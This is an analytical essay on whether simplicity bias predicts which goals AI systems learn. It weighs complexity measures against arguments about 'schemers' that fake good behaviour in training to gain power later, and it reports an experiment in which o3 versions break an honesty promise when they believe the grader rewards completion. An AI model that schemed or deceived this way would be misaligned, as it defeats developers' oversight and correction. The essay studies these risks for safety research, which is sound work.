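# Which conclusions about the goals AI systems learn hold under every plausible complexity measure

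## What does it mean to call a learned goal simple?

People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about what goals such systems will acquire in training, and many of their arguments appeal to simplicity. They reason that training favors simple solutions, so if one kind of goal is simpler than another, training will tend to produce the simpler kind. Some researchers conclude from this that advanced systems may well hide their real aims from their developers, while others appeal to simplicity to doubt that conclusion. But "simple" has several technical meanings, and a solution that is simple in one sense can be complex in another. It therefore matters which meaning an argument uses and whether its conclusion would still hold under a different one.

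### One behavior, several goals

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by scoring its outputs and repeatedly making small changes to the parameters that improve the score, usually with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The scores depend on what the model does, so they don't determine which goal it learns. The specified goal is the one developers intend the scores to teach, and the learned goal is the one the trained model actually has.

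Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a long report on whether AI systems will fake good behavior during training, imagines developers who reward a model for collecting gold coins during an "episode", roughly the period over which training pushes the model to do well. Several kinds of model could earn a perfect score:

- A "training saint" pursues the specified goal. It wants gold coins on the episode.
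- A model with a proxy goal wants gold things in general, and does just as well because coins were the only gold things around.
- A reward-seeker wants the reward for the episode, and collects coins because coins bring reward.
- A schemer has a goal of its own that reaches past the episode, such as owning as much gold as possible over all time. It behaves well in training in order to gain power later for that goal. Some sources call such a model "deceptively aligned".

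Carlsmith points out that if the same developers put these models somewhere with few gold coins and plenty of gold cupcakes, the saint keeps looking for coins while the model with the proxy goal takes the cupcakes. The second model has learned the wrong goal, but it is not scheming, because it has no plan involving its own training.

Something close to the proxy case has happened in practice. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game that gave a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as well as before. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues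 (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

More varied training can separate "get the coin" from "go right" because the two goals eventually lead to different moves. It is much less able to separate a schemer from a model with the intended goal, because a schemer will do whatever the developers reward for as long as it expects to gain by it. Reward-seekers raise a similar difficulty, since they behave as intended whenever that behavior is rewarded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, got around this by changing what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and gave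 two copies of each version opposite sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. The researchers then gave the models a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So the motive behind a model's good behavior can greatly affect what it does once circumstances change, although the test does not distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else.

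If several goals earn equally good scores, something other than the score must determine which one a model acquires. Machine-learning researchers call this the inductive bias of the training process. One candidate is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to pick, among solutions that fit the data equally well, those that are simpler according to some complexity measure. A complexity measure is any rule that assigns numbers to functions, programs or networks, with lower numbers counting as simpler. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) lists simplicity bias alongside the number of goals of each kind, the speed of the reasoning each requires, and habits left over from earlier training on human text.

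### Five families of measure

The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have a short description ("print 0 a million times"), whereas a million random digits almost certainly have none much shorter than the digits themselves. For a neural network, Carlsmith suggests imagining its algorithm rewritten in a language such as Python and asking how long the code would be. The answer depends on the language. Switching languages changes any description length by at most a fixed constant (the length of a translator program), so theorists often ignore the difference. But if two goals differ by only ten bits, a constant of a thousand bits could change which one counts as simpler. Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, so experimenters use stand-ins such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, which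 comes from file compression and is low for repetitive strings.

Parameter simplicity measures an algorithm by how few of the network's own parameters it uses, without rewriting it. A coin detector that uses 2,000 parameters is simpler than one that uses 10,000. Carlsmith mostly works with this measure, partly because it avoids an arbitrary choice of language and partly because SGD has to allocate a limited number of parameters. He leaves open exactly how to count the parameters an algorithm uses.

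A different approach measures a function's complexity by how rarely random parameters produce it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, write P(f) for the probability that randomly drawn parameters implement the function f. This probability is f's parameter-space volume, and −log₂ P(f) is f's complexity in bits. If one random network in a thousand always moves right and one in a million goes to the coin, always moving right is simpler by about ten bits. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate that the chance of drawing a close behavioral match to Pythia 31M, a small language model, is 1 in 10^360,000,000, which corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits.

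Sensitivity is how readily a function's output changes when its input changes slightly. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra et al., 2022) describes it as the counterpart of a curve's smoothness for inputs made of 0s and 1s. A function that copies the first digit of its input has low sensitivity, because only one digit matters. Parity, which reports whether the number of 1s is odd or even, has the highest possible sensitivity, because flipping any digit flips the answer. Yet parity takes only one line of code, so it is simple by description length and complex by sensitivity. A sensitivity measure can use the average over all inputs or only the most sensitive input. Frequency plays the same role for continuous inputs, so a slow wave is simpler than a rapid one.

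Computation time is the amount of work an algorithm does each time it runs. A short program can be very slow. For example, a few lines of code could play perfect chess by trying every continuation to the end of the game, but no computer could finish running them. Computation time matters for schemers because a schemer that wants gold later has to work out that it should collect coins now, whereas a training saint can just collect them. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger 2022), a talk by an AI safety researcher who considers scheming the default outcome of training, treats computation time as the only respect in which schemers are at a disadvantage.

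These measures apply to different kinds of object. Description length and parameter simplicity can apply to part of a model, including whatever part holds its goal. Volume and sensitivity, as researchers usually define them, apply to a complete function from inputs to outputs, and a goal gives rise to such a function only when combined with beliefs about the world and a way of making plans. Anyone who uses an experimental result about volume to argue about simple goals therefore has to explain how a simpler goal makes for a simpler function.

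### The goal alone, the goal given a world model, and the whole network

Hubinger pictures a model as having three parts: a world model, which represents how the world works (including the model's own training), an optimization procedure, which finds ways to achieve things, and an objective. On this picture

complexity of the model ≈ complexity of the world model + complexity of the optimization procedure + complexity of the goal.

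Any capable model needs the first two parts, so Hubinger treats them as equal across candidates and lets the goal make the whole difference.

A goal's complexity depends on whether one describes it from scratch. "Follow instructions helpfully and honestly" would take far more explaining than "collect gold coins" to a listener who knew nothing about people. But a capable model already has the concepts of honesty and of gold coins in its world model, and may need only a pointer that marks one of them as the thing to pursue. The relevant measure is then conditional complexity, the extra description length that the goal needs once the world model is available. In symbols, with W for the world model, G for the goal and K for description length, K(W, G) is roughly K(W) + K(G | W), and K(G | W) can be tiny even when K(G) is large. Carlsmith doubts that pointing at a complicated concept takes a much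 longer description than pointing at a simple one.

The other parts of the network may not be equally complex. A schemer has to reason about when to play along and when to stop, and Carlsmith notes that this reasoning may need parameters of its own. A schemer could therefore have the simpler goal and still be the more complex network. Mallen and Shlegeris observe that people who invoke simplicity usually mean the simplicity of the goal alone, not of all the weights that produce the behavior. Since SGD adjusts the whole network, a claim about the goal alone predicts something about training only if we also assume that the rest of the network is equally complex whichever goal it learns.

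### Simplicity that is only probability

Carlsmith also warns against "trivial simplicity", in which a hypothesis is called simpler only because it was more probable to begin with. Suppose a town has a thousand people, each equally likely to be the murderer. If half of them are men, "the murderer is a man" has a probability of one half and takes one bit of evidence to establish. If 125 of them are men with brown hair and a dog, "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" takes three bits. Calling the first hypothesis simpler because it takes fewer bits only restates that it was more probable. Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, is substantive because it starts from an independent notion of simplicity and makes a claim about probability that could be false.

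An argument that switches between the two senses of "simple" is circular. Suppose someone argues that most of the goals that would produce good behavior in training are schemers' goals, so a schemer is the more probable result. They then call scheming the "simpler" outcome and conclude that training favors schemers because it favors simplicity. This conclusion only repeats the first step, because "simpler" was used to mean "more probable". The argument also confuses a set with its members. Training is more likely to land in a large set of goals, but the size of the set doesn't show whether any particular goal in it has a short description. This objection applies to the part of Hubinger's talk that measures simplicity "as a first pass" by counting the models of each kind. It applies less to a slightly later part, which compares the simplest goal available to each kind, because that comparison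 could favor either kind.

The same mistake is easy to make when discussing experiments. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned color rather than shape. Calling color the simpler feature only restates this result unless someone measures the complexity of the two features separately.

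Parameter-space volume is itself a probability, so high-volume functions are by definition more likely to turn up in a random draw. It takes evidence to show that another complexity measure tracks volume, or that SGD ends up where random drawing would. Mingard and colleagues tested the first claim on functions that give a yes or no for each of 128 inputs. They scored the functions by Lempel-Ziv complexity, which doesn't depend on the network, and drew 100 million random parameter settings to see how often each function appeared. Simple functions appeared far more often, and P(f), the probability of drawing function f, stayed below roughly 2^(−aK(f)+b), where K(f) is the Lempel-Ziv score and a and b are constants. The bias weakened when they widened the range of the random parameters, so it isn't guaranteed by definition.

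### What a change of measure can change

Switching to a different complexity measure can affect an argument about goals in three ways. It can change which of two goals counts as simpler, only how much simpler it is, or whether the difference affects which goal training produces.

Size can mean two things. The absolute gap is the difference in complexity between two goals, measured in bits, whatever the size of the model. The fractional complexity is the complexity of a goal divided by the complexity of the whole model. Suppose goal A takes 20 bits, goal B takes 30, and the model takes a billion. The absolute gap is 10 bits, and the fractional complexity of B is three parts in a hundred million.

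Neither number determines how much simplicity affects selection, because that also depends on how strong the bias toward simplicity is. Suppose that A is ten bits simpler than B, and that the chance of ending up with a goal of complexity C falls off as 2^(−aC), the same form as Mingard and colleagues' upper bound. With a = 1, training is about a thousand times as likely to produce A as B. With a = 0.1 it is twice as likely, and with a = 0.01 it is only 7% more likely, a difference that almost any other influence could outweigh.

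A claim is measure-robust if it is true under every complexity measure in a stated set of plausible ones. The set has to exclude some measures, because otherwise hardly any comparison would qualify. For any goal, one can invent a description language in which a single symbol stands for that goal. A claim about which of two goals is simpler can be measure-robust even when the matching claim about how much simpler it is, or about which goal training selects, is not.

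### Path dependence

All of this assumes that one can predict the result of training by comparing the models it could produce. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of its training process. When path dependence is low, different runs produce much the same result, which a static property such as simplicity could in principle predict. High path dependence requires reasoning step by step about what the model learns first. For example, a model that came to care about gold coins before it understood that it was in training might keep that goal, even if a simpler one would have earned the same score.

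The evidence on path dependence is mixed. Hubinger's talk cites language models that generalized differently after near-identical training, but also work finding that SGD arrives at particular functions about as often as random sampling would. In 2022 Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence, while the joint post with Hebbar stayed mostly agnostic. Mallen and Shlegeris consider strong path dependence "somewhat plausible" and accept that it would make their prediction method much less useful. Path dependence probably also varies between training processes. Where it is strong, ranking finished goals by any complexity measure would not predict which goal the system learns, although simplicity might still influence which changes SGD makes during training.

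## Which complexity measures are plausible for trained networks, and do they agree?

Whether a claim is measure-robust depends on which measures are in the set. A measure should meet three conditions to be included. First, its definition must not refer to the conclusion. If a goal's simplicity were defined by how often training produces it, the claim that training favors simple goals would be circular. Parameter-space volume narrowly meets this condition because it concerns random draws rather than training runs. Second, researchers must be able to compute or estimate the measure, at least on small networks. Third, there must be evidence that training favors low values of the measure, since otherwise it can't help predict what training produces.

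Many papers show that networks with low complexity scores do better on new data. That makes a score useful, but it doesn't meet the last condition, because it doesn't show that training tends toward low scores. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) set somewhat different standards. They want a measure that applies to any task or architecture, that researchers can estimate on large models, and that developers can train against. They consider description length hard to estimate for neural networks, so in practice the set of plausible measures includes stand-ins for it.

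Parameter simplicity and computation time have the weakest support. According to Carlsmith, parameter simplicity could matter because a model that stores its goal in fewer parameters has more left for skills that earn reward. He sees some case that this saving matters more early in training, when few parameters do anything useful yet. These are reasons to expect training to favor goals that take fewer parameters, but they are not measurements of such a preference. Computation time has a different problem. A standard network performs the same number of operations whatever its parameters, so a fast algorithm saves nothing directly, although a slow one may take up layers that other skills need. Models that write out their reasoning before answering are an exception. Both measures stay in the set provisionally because people who argue about scheming rely on them.

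### Random parameters tend to give simple functions

Work on random networks connects parameter-space volume with description length. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a small network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. In 10 billion random draws of the parameters, some functions turned up again and again, although even one repeat would be unlikely if all functions were equally probable. The frequencies closely followed a rule in which the r-th most common function has a probability of about 1/(89r). If the rule also holds for functions too rare to observe, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

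The common functions were simple by several measures. The researchers mainly used Lempel-Ziv complexity, but functions also tended to be less probable when they were more sensitive or when the shortest logical formula the researchers could find for them was longer. The researchers then drew random parameters for a four-layer image network and recorded how it sorted 1,000 photographs into two classes. The more probable ways of sorting were again simpler, as measured by the share of photographs close to the boundary between the classes.

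The theory behind these experiments is weaker than it looks. The bound given earlier used Lempel-Ziv scores. With K(f) as the description length itself, it becomes

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f)+O(1)),

where O(1) is a constant that doesn't depend on f. As an upper bound, it prevents complex functions from being common, but it doesn't require simple functions to be. A process with no bias at all would satisfy it. If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of 2^−128, and no function needs much more than 128 bits, because one can always just list its 128 answers. The constant makes matters worse. It has to cover the length of a program that builds and runs the network, which could easily exceed 128 bits by itself.

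So the bound may be empty, because it can hold even if simplicity makes nothing more probable. Carlsmith has a similar worry about "trivial simplicity". Valle Pérez and colleagues concede that the theory doesn't prove that networks are biased. They claim only that any bias will follow the bound, so the case for a bias depends on the counts.

### Does gradient descent end up where random sampling would?

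Almost no randomly drawn network does anything useful, so the fair comparison is between networks trained with SGD and random networks that fit the training data.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with random sampling by training a network a million times to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Each run used 10,000 training images and stopped once the network got them all right. The researchers then recorded how it labeled 100 new images, which allows 2^100 possible outcomes. They estimated the results of random sampling with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches the behavior of infinitely wide random networks. SGD and the sampler had 913 outcomes in common, which accounted for 97.70% of SGD's runs and 99.96% of the sampler's. Average error on the new images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61%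 for the sampler. SGD's results also correlated strongly with the sampler's in experiments with clothing images, film reviews and radar data.

This is good evidence that volume meets the third condition, but the test was narrow. It treated two networks as computing the same function if they agreed on 100 images, and 10,000 training examples had already ruled out most alternatives.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, looked at what happens with less data. The volume hypothesis is the idea that networks generalize well because, among parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up most of the space. Earlier tests had disagreed. Random sampling did worse than SGD in experiments with at most 32 training examples, while a study with much more data found that typical solutions did about as well as SGD's, or better. Pakman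 and colleagues used networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, which let them estimate how many parameter settings had each combination of training and test accuracy. For their basic network on handwritten digits, they compared the typical setting that fit all the training data with the result of gradient descent:

| Training images | Typical random solution | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
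|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap also narrowed in most of the other comparisons, but for a deeper network it fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6.

These results fit with the close agreement at 10,000 examples. They also suggest that SGD has biases of its own, which matter most when the data leave many possibilities open. That could be the case for goals, since even an enormous training set may contain very little data that distinguishes one goal from another. Volume might then be a poor guide to which goal a model learns, though these experiments did not test that.

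Pakman and colleagues also argue that volume does not fundamentally explain generalization. Whether a solution generalizes well depends on the test data, whereas the bias toward simple functions comes from the network and how its parameters are drawn. In their view, when the right answer is simple, this bias gives good solutions large volumes.

### Measuring volume in larger networks

Counting random draws doesn't work for a large network, so Scherlis and Belrose start from a trained one. They move away from its parameters in random directions, measure how far they can go before its predictions noticeably change, and estimate the volume of the region inside. A few very long directions contribute most of the volume, and a simple average usually misses them, so the estimate is too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Sampling the flatter directions more often reduces the error, but they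 don't know how much error remains.

One experiment compared a normally trained image classifier with a "poisoned" one that was also rewarded for mistakes on a separate set of images. Both did well on the ordinary training data. The poisoned network generalized worse and ended up with the smaller volume, which means it was more complex. For much of training, however, it had the larger volume, apparently because the poisoning slowed its learning. Volume also shrank as networks learned, so training can produce complex networks despite a bias toward large volumes. That bias can only favor larger volumes among networks that perform about equally well.

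The number of bits also depends on the tolerance, which is how much behavior can change before the change counts as "noticeable". In the small language model Pythia 31M, the volume was roughly proportional to the tolerance raised to the power of half the number of parameters. With that scaling, making the tolerance ten times stricter would add about 50 million bits for a network of 30 million parameters. Anyone who divides a goal's complexity by the whole model's complexity therefore has to say which tolerance they are using.

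The local learning coefficient measures how fast the volume shrinks, not how large it is. Let V(c) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss (their error on the data) is at most c above the minimum. As c approaches zero,

V(c) ∝ c^λ,

and λ is the coefficient. Halving c divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify the network to the stricter tolerance. In this sense a low coefficient means that the network is easier to compress. If a network has one parameter x and its loss is x², then λ is 1/2. If the loss is x⁴, the valley is flatter and λ is 1/4. When every direction in a network with N parameters curves like x², λ is N/2.

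Scherlis and Belrose note that other researchers find values below N/2 in practice, whereas their own volumes shrank at the full N/2 rate. They suspect the difference arises because they tracked changes in predictions instead of loss, or because they weighted parameter settings by the distribution used to initialize the network. So whether a network seems to use all its parameters can depend on the choice between two closely related measures. The coefficient meets the first two conditions for inclusion in the set, but the support for its meeting the third is mostly indirect, through its connection with volume.

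### Sensitivity, frequency and polynomial degree

Zhang and colleagues cite early evidence from Rahaman and colleagues (2019) and Xu and colleagues (2020) that, for continuous inputs, networks learn low-frequency components earlier or more readily. For example, if the target is a slow wave with a rapid ripple on top, a network typically fits the slow wave first.

The strength of this preference depends on the network's design. Most networks apply a simple activation function at each artificial neuron. A common one is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an outer training loop to find new activation functions for more than 20 datasets. They measured complexity by total variation, which adds up how much a network's output rises and falls along a straight line between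 two training examples.

The new activation functions were hardly better than ReLU for classifying images, and some closely resembled a widely used smoothed version of it. On other tasks, they improved accuracy by helping networks represent more complex functions. Even with the same handwritten digits, ReLU was close to the best choice when the network had to pick a category, but not when it had to output the digit as a number. Low sensitivity therefore meets the third condition better for some architectures than for others, so anyone claiming measure-robustness has to state which kind of network the claim covers.

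Measures within this family can also disagree. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) point out that a function can have high total variation just because its outputs are large. Multiplying every output by ten multiplies total variation by ten without changing the function's shape. They proposed comparing a network's sensitivity to the coarse features of an image with its sensitivity to fine detail. They then made the activation functions in CLIP, OpenAI's image-and-text model, progressively smoother and fine-tuned each version. In one version of CLIP, the ratio of coarse to fine sensitivity rose from 1.59 to 2.42, which suggests much simpler networks, while total variation stayed at 0.31 or 0.32. They prefer their own measure because it responds to the smoothing, but that counts in its favor only if smoothing makes a network simpler.

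Zhang and colleagues also follow a network's output along a line between two examples, but fit a polynomial to it. A straight line has degree 1, and a curve with more wiggles needs a higher degree. Their "effective degree" gives more weight to higher-degree terms and is averaged over many lines. Across 27 training setups for an image classifier, it correlated at 0.94 with the gap between training and test accuracy. This shows that the measure is informative about generalization, but not that training favors low degrees.

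Their experiment on grokking provides more direct evidence on that. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. They trained a network on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Its effective degree rose during memorization, peaked around the time it began to generalize, and then fell. The network fit the training data both before and after it generalized, but its later solution had a lower effective degree and was simpler in that sense. Yet the overall size of its parameters, another popular measure of complexity, kept growing throughout, which taken alone would suggest that the network was becoming more complex.

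Any preference for low degree is also far from complete. When the researchers penalized effective degree while training a different image classifier, its accuracy on new images rose from 87.80% to 90.82%, so ordinary training had evidently left some room for simpler solutions.

### Compression as a predictor of what networks learn

The most direct test of description length comes from Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat learning as a problem of sending someone the correct labels for a dataset in as few bits as possible. One can send a model first and then only the corrections that its predictions require. Leaving out randomness that no model could predict, the cost is

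total cost = L + N × D,

where L is the length of the model's description, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of bits per example lost to imperfect predictions. With little data, a crude but short model is cheapest. A more complex model takes over when

N > (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex).

For example, if the complex model takes 5,000 more bits to describe but saves half a bit per example, it becomes worthwhile after 10,000 examples.

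A test of this theory used images of handwritten digits that gave a network three ways to tell whether a digit was low or high: its shape, its color, and a small watermark. The color was easy to learn but unreliable. The watermarks were reliable, but the network had to memorize many patterns to use them. The theory predicted that networks would switch from using color to shape, or from shape to watermark, once they had enough data. Across many variants, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually rather than all at once as predicted, and the theory so far covers only models that each rely on a separate feature.

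This reasoning could be somewhat circular. The researchers estimated L by training networks on data in which only one feature was informative and adding up the excess errors the networks made before learning it. A "simple" feature is therefore one that this kind of network learns quickly, so it is not very surprising that networks prefer it. But the prediction could have been wrong, because the researchers measured each feature alone and then predicted what would happen when features competed, and at what dataset sizes. They also suggest that pretraining shortens the description of a complex solution because the network already contains some of the structure that solution needs, which is close to the idea of conditional complexity.

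When two goals lead to the same behavior in training, models with those goals fit the data equally well. D_simple − D_complex is then zero, so no amount of further data will cause a switch, and the formula separates the models only by description length. This would apply to a schemer that behaves perfectly in training and a model that pursues the specified goal. How strongly a given difference in bits would affect the outcome is a separate question.

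### Where the measures agree and where they part

The table uses four functions of seven inputs to show the pattern. Average sensitivity is the share of single-digit changes to the input that alter the answer. Output entropy is 0 if the function always gives the same answer and 1 if it gives both answers equally often. Valle Pérez and colleagues describe it as a weak measure of complexity.

| Function | Description length | Average sensitivity | Output entropy |
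|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | Very short | 0 | 0 |
| Copies the first digit | Very short | 1/7 | 1 |
| Parity (is the number of 1s odd?) | Very short | 1 | 1 |
| A typical random function | About 128 bits | About 1/2 | About 1 |

All three measures rank the constant function as simpler than the random one and, when the inputs are continuous, smooth functions as simpler than erratic ones. Nearly all possible functions are random-looking, because there are far fewer short descriptions than functions. Fewer than one in 200 million of the 2^128 functions has a description shorter than 100 bits. So when experimenters find that training favors structured functions over random-looking ones, the choice of measure makes little difference.

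The choice of measure matters a great deal for parity, which sensitivity ranks as more complex than even a random function. Entropy can't distinguish the last three functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that it also misses differences that affect how well networks generalize. Among target functions that all had an entropy of 1, networks generalized better on those with lower Lempel-Ziv complexity.

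The goals that people worry about in AI systems are all highly structured, unlike a random table of answers. "Collect gold coins", "get reward" and "gain power to make paperclips" each have a short description for a system that understands the words. Complexity measures can therefore disagree about which of two such goals is simpler, and for some pairs they do.

Nearly all the evidence here comes from small functions and classifiers, mostly of images, and none of it measures the complexity of a goal. The Pythia estimate is for a language model, but it covers everything the network does. In the experiment closest to the subject, Zhang and colleagues penalized effective degree in agents that learned to play four video games from the same suite as the coin game described earlier. The penalized agents generalized better to unseen levels, but the researchers measured only how well the agents played,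 not what the agents were trying to get.

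## Which measure does each side of the scheming debate rely on?

Complexity measures can rank two well-structured goals differently, so it matters which one an argument about scheming uses. In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger measures simplicity by code length and concludes that training will produce schemers by default. Belrose and Pope appeal to other properties of neural networks in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) and put the chance that scheming will emerge on its own at perhaps 0.1% or less.

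### Hubinger's argument from code length

Hubinger assumes training so varied and demanding that any model which does well in it must fully understand what the developers want. The candidates that remain differ only in why they comply. He illustrates this with an analogy he credits to Buck Shlegeris, in which God is looking for people who will follow the Bible:

- Jesus Christ follows it because he already wants exactly what God wants. The corresponding model has the specified goal built in.
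- Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible says, and he studies it to find out. The corresponding model has a pointer to what its developers want.
- Blaise Pascal follows it because he is afraid of going to hell, and would rather be doing something else, such as mathematics. The corresponding model is a schemer.

To predict which kind training will produce, Hubinger considers two biases. One is toward simplicity, which he measures by the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm in the network's weights. The other is toward speed, meaning low computation time. He says training certainly has other biases, but he focuses on these two because he feels he understands them well enough to analyze.

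The simplicity argument starts from Hubinger's division of a model into a world model, an optimization procedure and an objective. It has five steps:

1. All candidates need essentially the same world model, because they have to do well in the same demanding environment.
2. They also need essentially the same optimization procedure, because they have to handle the same wide range of tasks.
3. Any difference in code length must therefore come from the objective.
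4. A built-in goal has to spell out everything the developers want. A pointer has to spell out enough to pick out the right thing in every situation. A schemer needs only the simplest goal that concerns the long term, such as having gold coins, because any such goal gives it a reason to behave well in training.
5. Built-in goals and pointers both take more code as the specified goal gets more complicated, but the schemer's goal does not. Once the specified goal is complicated enough, the schemer has the shortest code.

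In symbols, let C be the length of the specified goal written out in full, p the length of the shortest adequate pointer to it, and s the length of the simplest long-term goal. The schemer is simplest when

s < min(C, p).

Suppose C is 5,000 bits and s is 30. The schemer is then 4,970 bits simpler than the model with the built-in goal. But it is only 10 bits simpler than the pointer model if a 40-bit pointer is enough, and 5 bits more complex if a 25-bit pointer is enough. The argument therefore depends on whether p grows with C.

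Hubinger thinks pointers are complex because short ones go wrong. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees will usually follow its mother, but not if a human raised it. Similarly, a model might learn to do what a certain person says, or what the head of the company says. Each of these rules fails in some situations. Training that is demanding enough would expose these failures, and fixing them makes the pointer longer.

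The schemer has a similar problem, though. To behave perfectly in training, it must be able to work out from its world model what training rewards in every situation. If it can do that, another model could aim directly at whatever the schemer works out. Someone at the talk suggested that the reward signal might be easy to point to. Hubinger replied that "the reward signal" could mean several things, such as a mathematical function or the values in certain transistors, and that it is usually complicated to describe in terms of the model's environment. He added that developers could construct cases in which the signal doesn't match their intentions. These are reasons to think that p isn't tiny, but they don't show that it keeps growing as the specified goal gets more complicated. If we use conditional complexity, which takes the world model as given, we have to compare how complex it is to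 point to what the developers want with how complex it is to point to gold coins in the long term, and Hubinger doesn't estimate either.

Measuring complexity by code length also explains why Hubinger doesn't count the schemer's extra reasoning against it. Another listener objected that a schemer must be more complex, since it needs its own goal and has to model the training process. Hubinger answered that it needs more computation but no more code. A schemer works out what its developers want while it is running, and the result exists only in its activations, the temporary values a network computes for each input. By the same measure, a program that prints a million digits of pi is simple because its code is short, even though its output is long. Hubinger's reply relies on step 2, since it assumes that general planning ability is enough for scheming. If deciding when to play along takes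 dedicated machinery, as Carlsmith thinks it might, the schemer needs extra code too.

Hubinger compares only the simplest goal of each kind, arguing that this approximates the probability of the whole kind. If each extra bit halves a goal's probability, one 20-bit goal is as likely as 1,024 different 30-bit goals combined, so the approximation is good unless a kind includes a great many slightly longer goals. If the bias toward simplicity were one-tenth as strong, two 30-bit goals would match the 20-bit one, and the number of goals of each kind could easily matter more than which kind includes the simplest goal.

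Hubinger applies this argument only to the case of low path dependence, where training reliably ends up in much the same place. He supports that picture partly with work by Mingard and colleagues, who compared SGD with random sampling. Their results concern parameter-space volume, but Hubinger ranks the goals by code length. The argument therefore depends on the two measures agreeing about goals, but researchers have compared them mostly on small functions.

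For high path dependence, he relies on yet another sense of "simple", which is how few changes SGD has to make to the current model. He imagines a model that has picked up rough goals, such as liking gold coins, and has then learned a lot about its training. It now understands what the developers want, but its goals keep it from fully acting on that understanding. Making those goals long-term fixes this at once, because the model then has its own reason to do whatever training rewards. Correcting a pointer would take many small steps. This sense of simplicity measures the distance from one model to another, so a model could be simple to reach and still have long code.

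Even if every step of Hubinger's argument holds, it establishes only that the schemer has an advantage, not how large that advantage is. He remarks that if the intended kind of model is behind by 10 bits, developers could perhaps make up the difference by combining several models, but a gap of 10,000 bits might force them to rethink how they train.

### Speed and double descent

Hubinger concedes that a schemer needs more computation time than a model with a pointer, because the schemer has to work out that doing what training rewards will serve its long-term goal. The model with a pointer only has to look up what it points to.

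Hubinger doesn't find this very reassuring, because he expects developers to move away from training methods that favor speed. They build bigger models because extra computation allows simpler but slower algorithms, which do better. He also cites double descent, in which a network's error on new data first falls as the network gets larger, then rises to a peak at around the size where it can only just fit its training data, and then falls again. He showed a graph of this for language models trained to translate that differed in the size of their internal representation. Error on new text was worst at the smallest size that fit the training data almost perfectly. Hubinger treats the model of that size as the one that a strong preference for speed would select, and infers that such a preference generalizes badly. He thinks this is because patterns in the real world tend to have short descriptions,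 whether or not they are fast to compute.

The graph cannot support all of this, because it varies the size of the models but not how long they take to run. A wider network does more arithmetic for each word, but it doesn't take more sequential steps, because the added units work in parallel. The schemer is at a disadvantage because it needs extra sequential steps of reasoning. To test whether a preference for fewer steps harms generalization, researchers would have to vary the number of layers while holding the parameter count fixed, or penalize models for long reasoning.

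If "speed" instead means the total amount of arithmetic, width is relevant, but a network's size only limits how much computation its algorithm can use. A large network might contain a fast algorithm and leave much of its capacity unused. The number of parameters is also at least as close to parameter simplicity as it is to speed, so one could equally take the graph as evidence that algorithms with few parameters generalize badly. That conclusion would have the same flaw, because a large network can also contain an algorithm that uses few of its parameters.

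Choosing the smallest model that fits the data is also about the strongest possible preference for small models. If scheming takes only a few extra steps, a mild penalty on computation might discourage it, and the graph doesn't show how much a mild penalty would hurt performance. The graph fits Hubinger's broader point that bigger models often generalize better, which is a good reason to expect developers to keep building them.

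Hubinger thinks double descent happens because SGD prefers the simplest algorithm available, but new algorithms don't become available in order of simplicity as a network grows. He predicts that double descent would disappear if they did. Confirming this would support his view that SGD prefers simple algorithms, but it would not show what happens when training favors fast ones.

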